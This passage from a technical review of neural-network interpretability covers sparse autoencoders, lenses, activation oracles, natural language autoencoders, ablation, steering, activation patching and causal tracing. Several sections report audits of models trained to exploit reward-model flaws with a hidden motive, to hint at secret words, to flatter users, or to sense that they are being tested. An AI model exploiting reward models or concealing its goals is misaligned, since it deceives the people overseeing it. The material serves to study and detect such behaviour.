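On HaluEval, the non-linear method beats logistic regression by only 0.3 points. On FAVA, it leads linear regression by 2.3 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty of about 4. Combining layers helped on both benchmarks, which suggests that the signs of a hallucination are spread over several layers, but a single layer did best on a third benchmark. The probes had training examples from each benchmark while the models had only a prompt, which makes the large gap between the probes and the direct questions less surprising.

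Beaglehole and colleagues also added the vectors to the model's activations, which steered its output towards, for example, Shakespearean English or a particular programming language. Steering is better evidence than detection that the model uses these directions.

### Concepts missing from the list

These methods can find only the concepts on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching an unlisted concept will score badly, and such a neuron may also be labeled with a similar concept that is on the list. One neuron in their scene network was labeled "crosswalk", but a person who looked at its images wrote "horizontal lines".

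Even with two million classes, Dalal and colleagues' program can use only the objects that people had tagged in the photographs. It would probably name a neuron that responded to dim light after some object common in dim rooms. In TabPFN, the neurons that matched no diagnostic code might encode nothing in particular, or they might track something precise about patients that has no code. Testing more concepts could reveal which, but only if someone thought of the right one and could label examples of it.

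## Finding concepts nobody named in advance

To look for concepts without a predefined list, an analyst can either train a second network to break a layer's activations into recurring parts and then name those parts, or translate the activations directly into words. Either method produces readable output for almost any activation, so the hard part is telling whether the output describes the layer or is an artifact of the tool.

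### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activations, $f$ is the strengths and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $b$ terms are constants called biases. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the layer, and the columns form the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, in case the layer stores concepts in superposition.

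Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without this term, the encoder could produce tidy strengths that don't preserve the original activations. The second term penalises the total strength, which favours describing each activation with few directions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The directions all have length 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

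The two-neuron layer's activations for "The dog barked" are (3, 4), which represent past tense at strength 5 and no plural. In this example, the dictionary has three directions, and the encoder multiplies the activations by those same directions. Each encoder bias is −0.5, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Direction | Direction × activations | After the bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
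| (0.8, −0.6) | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |

With no decoder bias, the reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). It misses by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25, so the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. A perfect reconstruction would need a strength of 5, which gives a loss of 5, so training makes the strength slightly too low.

A dictionary made of the two neurons themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would need both directions for this sentence, and its loss could not fall below 6.5. The penalty can therefore lead training to the past-tense direction without anyone having mentioned tense. This works only if the training text includes each concept without the other. If every past-tense sentence also had a plural subject at the same strength, the activations would always be multiples of (7, 1), and the dictionary would need only one direction for the pair. *From Approximation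 to Emergence* makes the general point that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

The directions come without names, so analysts label them much as they label neurons, from the text that activates each one most. These labels have the same weaknesses as neuron labels, and directions from dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also get plausible labels.

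### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in 2023 by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, was an influential test of this method. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a very small transformer into more than 4,000 directions. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew and nutrition statements each had their own directions. An evaluator who didn't know which were which found the directions much easier to interpret than the neurons. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted activations better for directions than for neurons. Artificially activating a direction changed the model's text in the expected way.

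Some directions looked odd at first, such as one that responded to the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. Hundreds of others responded to "the" in other settings. The materials science direction makes words such as "magnetic" and "coupling" more likely to come next, which explains its response, since those words often follow "the" in that field. An analyst who labels a direction only by the text that activates it can miss its effect on the model's output.

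A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries with up to about 34 million directions on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers than a feed-forward layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. One direction they found, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

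The researchers chose the layer based on what they expected it to contain and did not rank layers by the effect of removing them. The bridge direction also doesn't show which layer wrote the information to the residual stream, a limitation of any reading taken there.

### Why confidence fell

Training a dictionary twice on the same data can give different results, which makes it a less reliable guide to the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 directions for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the directions appeared under different seeds. An analyst might report the other 90,000 or more as contents of the layer, though a second run would not reproduce them. Paulo and Belrose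 saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that use the penalty described above were more stable than the newer TopK type, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

Directions that fail to recur may still be real, because two dictionaries may each find part of a larger set of concepts or divide the same concepts differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but should not be treated as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. Before reporting that a layer encodes something, an analyst can check with little extra effort that a dictionary trained with another seed also finds it.

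The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. As it grows, one direction tends to split into several, so a single direction for "the" may become separate directions for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues saw this as a way to adjust the level of detail. But the number of concepts an analyst finds in a layer then depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

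Splitting can also damage the general direction. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a layer has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for "snake", and the word "snake" has both at strength 1. Using both adds 2 to the penalty. A single direction halfway between them describes the same activations at strength √2, about 1.41, so the penalty favors it. The "starts with S" direction then stays at zero for "snake", so its label is wrong for this word, although it works for most others.

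Dictionaries also leave out part of the activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left out up to 35 per cent of the variation. The missing part could be important, because a small contribution can determine the answer, as in the three-layer example used earlier to test cosine scores.

The most discouraging results came from practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on dictionary strengths and on raw activations for 113 datasets, including conditions where a dictionary might help, such as few examples or wrong labels. The probes trained on dictionary strengths sometimes did better on a single dataset but had no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a simple linear probe detected harmful requests better than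 sparse autoencoders did, especially kinds of requests missing from its training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This is less surprising because a probe can use whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, while a dictionary is limited to the directions it already has and loses some of the information.

#### Discovery instead of detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The negative results mostly concern concepts that already have names and labelled examples, so a probe is available for them. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be learned without names or labelled examples.

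*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, without anyone having to guess them beforehand. It trains a sparse autoencoder on representations of words in context, joined to the probabilities that the models gave those words.

Discovery is harder to score than detection, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A second language model, acting as auditor, had to find out why the target behaved strangely.

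Giving the auditor a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help. The autoencoder's dictionary had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. In an earlier audit of the same kind of target, auditors had succeeded with a dictionary trained on the target's own data, which included documents describing the flaws. So a dictionary can reveal a concept the analyst hadn't thought of, but probably only if its training text contains that concept often enough. The researchers who ran this test were presenting a rival method, but the earlier audit supports the same conclusion.

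#### Curved representations

A straight direction suits a concept that can be stronger or weaker, but it suits the days of the week less well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines more generally whether sparse autoencoders can capture representations that lie on such curves and surfaces, called manifolds.

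The loss function helps explain why this is difficult. If the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, two axes are enough to locate any of them. But a day halfway between the axes would need a total strength of 1.41, while a direction pointing straight at that day would need only 1. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a separate direction for each day. All seven labels would be accurate, but the list would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or that a network could count forward three days by rotating the circle. For a continuous quantity such as the time of day, a larger dictionary would divide the circle into smaller arcs. This may cause some of the splitting described above.

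### Reading a layer with the model's own vocabulary

A transformer already has a way of turning activations into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, $W_U$, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A family of methods called lenses applies this last step to an earlier layer:

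$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $M_\ell$ is a matrix that translates the layer's activations into the form used at the end of the network. The lenses differ in how they obtain $M_\ell$.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the activations as they are. This works reasonably well in late layers but can mislead in early ones. Suppose $W_U$ has the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and the activation at an early layer is (1, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the scores are 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", so the logit lens shows "dog". If later layers always swap the two numbers, the final activation is (3, 1) and the model outputs "cat". The error comes from using the same coordinates for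 every layer, not from anything the lens learned, since it has no trained parts.

The tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix and a constant for each layer so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. But a trained lens could match that prediction using different information than the model does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, which introduced the tuned lens, therefore tested whether the directions that most affected the lens's prediction also affected the model's, and found that they tended to.

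Training a lens to match the model's output does little to make it show the steps before that output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the answer early instead of those steps. They found even the logit lens more useful for revealing them.

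#### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, instead measured how each layer affects what comes later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final stream at the same or a later token $t'$. Averaging this derivative over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives $J_\ell$, which is used as $M_\ell$. In the cat and dog example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so the lens would show "cat". Averaging separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in a particular sentence. Because the average includes effects on later tokens, the lens can also show words that the model might say eventually but isn't about to say.

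In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

A lens always ranks some word first, even if the activations hold nothing that words can describe, so Gurnee and colleagues needed evidence that such readings were real. As one check, they ran a control without the instruction to think about a concept, and the concept almost never appeared in the lens while the model copied or read the text.

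The researchers also changed the activations. They asked the model to think of a sport and read "soccer" from the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby". Over many such swaps, the new word was among the model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time.

They acknowledge that this success follows partly from their method, because they had defined these directions by their effect on the output. For a more informative comparison, they separately derived concept vectors from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about each concept. They split each vector into the part that could be built from a few lens directions, which they call its J-space component, and the remainder.

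| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New word reached the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Everything else | About 93% | 5% |

Both changes had the same size, so the small part of the representation that the lens can read almost entirely determined what the model reported. The remainder's effect on these swaps fell to zero when the researchers also prevented it from re-creating the concept in the J-space at later layers.

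The lens misses most of what a layer encodes. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, and the model could still speak fluently with it suppressed, though it struggled with complex reasoning. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary.

### Asking a language model to describe the activations

A list of single words leaves the analyst to work out how they fit together. Other methods use a language model to produce phrases or whole explanations. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by activation patching. An analyst

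1. runs the model on some text and records its activations at one token,
2. gives a second copy of the model a prompt to complete, such as "The name of the city is",
3. inserts the recorded activations into the second run, and
4. reads what the second copy writes.

No training is needed if both copies are the same model. A related method, latent interpretation tuning, trains the second copy to answer questions about the activations it receives.

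The original tests checked the decoder's answers against known facts. For example, given activations from a text about the United States and a question about its currency, the decoder should produce "dollar". But the decoder is a second copy of the language model, so it has learned facts like this in training. If it can identify the United States from the activations, it can produce "dollar" even if they contain nothing about currency.

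Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving the model only the original text and the question, without the activations. They compared average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

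Patchscopes did worst, even though Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting the activations at each layer in turn and counting the answer as correct if any attempt succeeded. The test evidently can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the input text. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained decoder's on most of the six kinds of fact.

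They then invented people, trained the first copy on their biographies, and asked the decoder about them. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained decoder gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries.

The reverse test is more damaging. The researchers taught the decoder facts about imaginary people that the first copy had never seen, and the decoder reported these facts anyway, getting favourite foods right 45 per cent of the time. Luck explains some of this, since there were at most ten possible answers, but hardly all. An analyst would have wrongly concluded that the first copy had learned these facts.

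#### Activation oracles

The obvious remedy is to test a decoder on information found in neither the input text nor the decoder. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with a decoder trained on a much wider range of tasks. The decoder learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts from their activations, and predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from. It received activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network.

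An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after its second layer the method adds a recorded activation $v$ to the stream $h$ at each of them:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction is the activation scaled to length 1, and multiplying it by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as the oracle's stream. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (0, 200), the stream becomes (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The activation's original size therefore can't overwhelm the oracle's own processing.

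Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on altered versions of the model, some of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the unaltered model, so it couldn't have learned the word beforehand, and the word wasn't in the prompt. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

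On the shuffled biographies, oracles for three openly released models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. This is good evidence that some of the answers came from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess when they have little information. The activations themselves may partly explain the low score, since linear probes reached only 25 per cent on a similar dataset.

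Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can filter out some of its errors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Without the filter, 46.6 per cent of its answers were right. With it, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases had an answer at all. In 1,000 cases, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and discard about 283 others that were also correct. It therefore suits an analyst who would rather have no explanation than a false one.

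Bauer and colleagues also found that the scoring method can hide what an oracle detects. One oracle answered "no" to nearly every question about whether a model was flattering the user, so its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But ranking the cases by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" placed a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83 per cent of the time.

#### Natural language autoencoders

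An oracle's question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, avoid asking one by applying the idea of an autoencoder to text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

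$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{mean squared error of guessing the average activation}}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries in ordinary English. To check for a hidden code in the final versions, they paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

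The researchers also tested whether an explanation matched something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

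This could have happened because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more common, though neither word names a number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through the public version of the model.

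Explanations still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so a high FVE doesn't guarantee accuracy.

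These checks cover only claims about the text, because there is no original against which to check claims about what the model was "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such claim, that the model suspected it was being tested, by varying how much its situation resembled a test. The explanations mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote the tests to look realistic, the explanations mentioned testing as often as before or less often. This supports using the explanations to compare situations, but doesn't show that any particular explanation is right.

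In the audit described earlier, an auditor without access to the training data could identify the hidden motive using a natural language autoencoder, while the sparse autoencoder had not helped. Some explanations named the fictional study from which the target had learned about the flaws. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the study too. Li and colleagues found that decoders' output in this situation reflected the decoders' own knowledge. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead to follow up, but the result would be stronger evidence about what a layer encodes if the verbalizer had started from a model that had never been trained on the study.

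### Which layers can be put into words

The audit's findings also depended on which layer was read. Explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through named specific biases but not the general idea behind them.

Oracles also work best at a particular depth. Bauer and colleagues tried several layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best single-layer results from layer 22, 62 per cent of the way through the model. Using layers 21 to 25 together worked even better.

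The Jacobian lens gives a fuller picture because it can read every layer in the same way. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. Abstract concepts appeared after that, and the next word of the output replaced them in the last few layers. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also place the J-space within a band of intermediate layers.

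The most influential layers are not always the easiest to put into words. In the experiments on Llama and Mixtral, removing the first few layers did the most damage, but the Jacobian lens shows almost nothing readable in that region of Claude. Llama's critical layers for mathematics are about halfway through, where these methods are more likely to find something readable. This comparison is only suggestive because it spans different models. If the pattern holds, an analyst who starts by ranking layers will sometimes find an influential layer that none of these decoders can describe, and will have to change that layer to learn what it does.

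## Testing a guess by changing the layer

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can show what a layer's activations hold, but the later weights determine whether the network uses it. Two networks could share the two-neuron layer, and so have the same activations for every sentence, even though only one uses the plural. To tell them apart, an analyst can change the activations and see whether the output changes.

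### Removing a direction

Deleting one direction is a more precise test than deleting a whole layer. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the activations $a$ have strength $a \cdot v$ along it, and the analyst replaces that strength with another value, $s$:

$$a' = a + (s - a \cdot v)\,v$$

The common kinds of ablation differ in the choice of $s$:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average strength over a dataset.
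- Resample ablation sets it to the strength on some other input.

The activations for "The dogs barked" are (7, 1), with a strength of 5 along the past-tense direction (0.6, 0.8). Zero ablation gives (4, −3), which are also the activations for "The dogs bark", and the tense score falls to 0. If half the sentences in the dataset are in the past tense, mean ablation gives (5.5, −1) and a score of 2.5. Resampling gives a score of 5 or 0 depending on the sentence drawn, so the analyst has to repeat it many times.

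Zero happens to mean "present tense" here, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it has no special meaning in general. Suppose a direction has strength 9 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones. Zero ablation then creates a state that no sentence produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the strength to 10, which is closer to normal but also never occurs, while resampling always gives 9 or 11.

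Deleting a random direction is a useful control. If it does as much harm as deleting the direction thought to encode the concept, the original result means little. If deleting the chosen direction changes nothing, the network may still use the concept, because other components can compensate, as they do when layers are removed.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead of removing it:

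$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations for "The dogs bark" gives (7, 1), so the network behaves as if the sentence were in the past tense. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that ordinary inputs ever activate it.

The addition can also be too large. With $\alpha$ = 50 the activations become (34, 37), far outside the range the later layers received in training, and the resulting malfunction can look like a change of topic or style. An analyst can guard against this by trying several strengths and comparing the results with those of random directions of the same length. An addition that works on one prompt may also fail on others. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) cites several studies in which the effect of a fixed steering vector varied with the context or even reversed.

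### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement values from a real run of the network on a chosen input. Suppose the analyst wants to know where a language model represents which landmark a sentence is about. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The analyst

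1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations,
2. runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output, and
3. runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but with the activations at one place overwritten by the saved ones.

The output is usually measured by a logit difference. A word's logit is the score the model gives it before turning scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

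$$\text{recovered effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching, the recovered effect is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75.

A patched activation also carries the results of earlier layers, so several layers in a row can each score 0.75 or more. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the patched component alone produces three-quarters of the effect. For this reason researchers sweep across layers, positions in the text and pairs of prompts instead of relying on a single patch, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes.

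Patching also works in the other direction, by copying corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the version above denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring it is sufficient. Their example of the difference uses a component C that reads from A and B and is the only one that directly affects the output.

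| | Denoising one component has an effect for | Noising one component has an effect for |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

An analyst who used only one method could therefore miss two of the three components. Backup components, which take over when others fail, behave as shown in the second row.

Neither method shows whether A affects C directly or through something in between. Path patching can show this by changing only what one component passes to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as an extension of the method to the connections between components.

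### Choosing the prompts and the measure

Patching locates only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give these alternatives for a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

| Change to the prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Which landmark it is, and the recall of its location |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language of the prompt |
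| "city of" changed to "country of" | Which fact about the landmark the prompt asks for |

A component that recognises statements about places would not appear in the first comparison, because it does the same thing for both landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a network and a wide range of changes for confirming an explanation.

The choice of measure also affects the result. The table below gives scores for two patches, assuming that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. The clean and corrupted logit differences are still 4 and −2.

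| Logit difference after patching | Recovered logit difference | Recovered probability of "Paris" | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |

Measuring accuracy reduces a partial effect to all or nothing. Measuring probability distorts the effect less predictably, because the same rise in logit difference can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

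Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. They counted a component as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. One attention head, a unit within an attention layer, was already known to harm performance on this task. But the corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03, so the head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The head scored −0.022 and the cut-off was −0.027, so it wasn't detected. They did detect it when they measured the logit difference instead.

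The logit difference can produce false positives. A patch that only damages the model may give Paris and Rome equal logits, which raises the logit difference from −2 to 0. That counts as a recovered effect of 0.33, although the patch supplied no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most but advise checking the two logits separately.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

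The best-known use of patching was an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt. They then restored the clean activations at one place at a time. They called this method causal tracing.

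The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When they held the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, so its effect must have passed through the feed-forward layers above.

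They proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact.

#### Editing a fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model would give a false answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that returns an output for each key, where the key is the list of neuron activations for a subject. They searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris", then altered $W$ to return it for the Space Needle's key, $k_*$. Without a correction that protects other stored facts, the edit is

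$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

Suppose the layer returns (3, 0) for the key (1, 0), and the output required for "Paris" is (0, 3). The edit adds (−3, 3) to the first column of $W$, so the layer returns (0, 3). The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) depends only on the second column, so it stays the same.

After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically all of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was more likely 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits carried over to new wordings best at around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

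#### Tracing did not predict where edits work

The agreement was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at several layers. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but many of the facts seemed to be stored in other layers, such as 16 to 20.

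If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues found that the correlation between editing success and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. They then measured how much of the variation in editing success could be explained by the choice of layer and how much by the tracing effect.

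| Factors used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures may make tracing look slightly worse than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did little better in experiments where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent. It did best when they made editing resemble tracing as closely as possible, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

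The result shows that tracing a fact doesn't reveal which layer to edit. It also removes one of the main arguments for the tracing result, because a successful edit at one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there if edits succeed at most other layers too. Many earlier studies had used successful edits to validate their findings.

Causal tracing may still be right about where information is during a normal run, even though its results don't match the editing results. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing revealed the role of feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. They explain the mismatch by proposing that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute.

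#### A weaker peak with other prompts

Zhang and Nanda later found that the tracing result depends on the method. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts to compare adding random noise with replacing the subject by a similar one. With noise, GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers had a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

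They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that have nothing to do with the fact. In the task where the model predicts who receives something, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, whereas replacing a name switched their attention from one to the other. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

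The original experiments also restored several neighbouring feed-forward layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. So the evidence supports a broad band of layers more than any particular one. How important the subject's last token appears also depends on the measure. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference.

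### The subspace illusion

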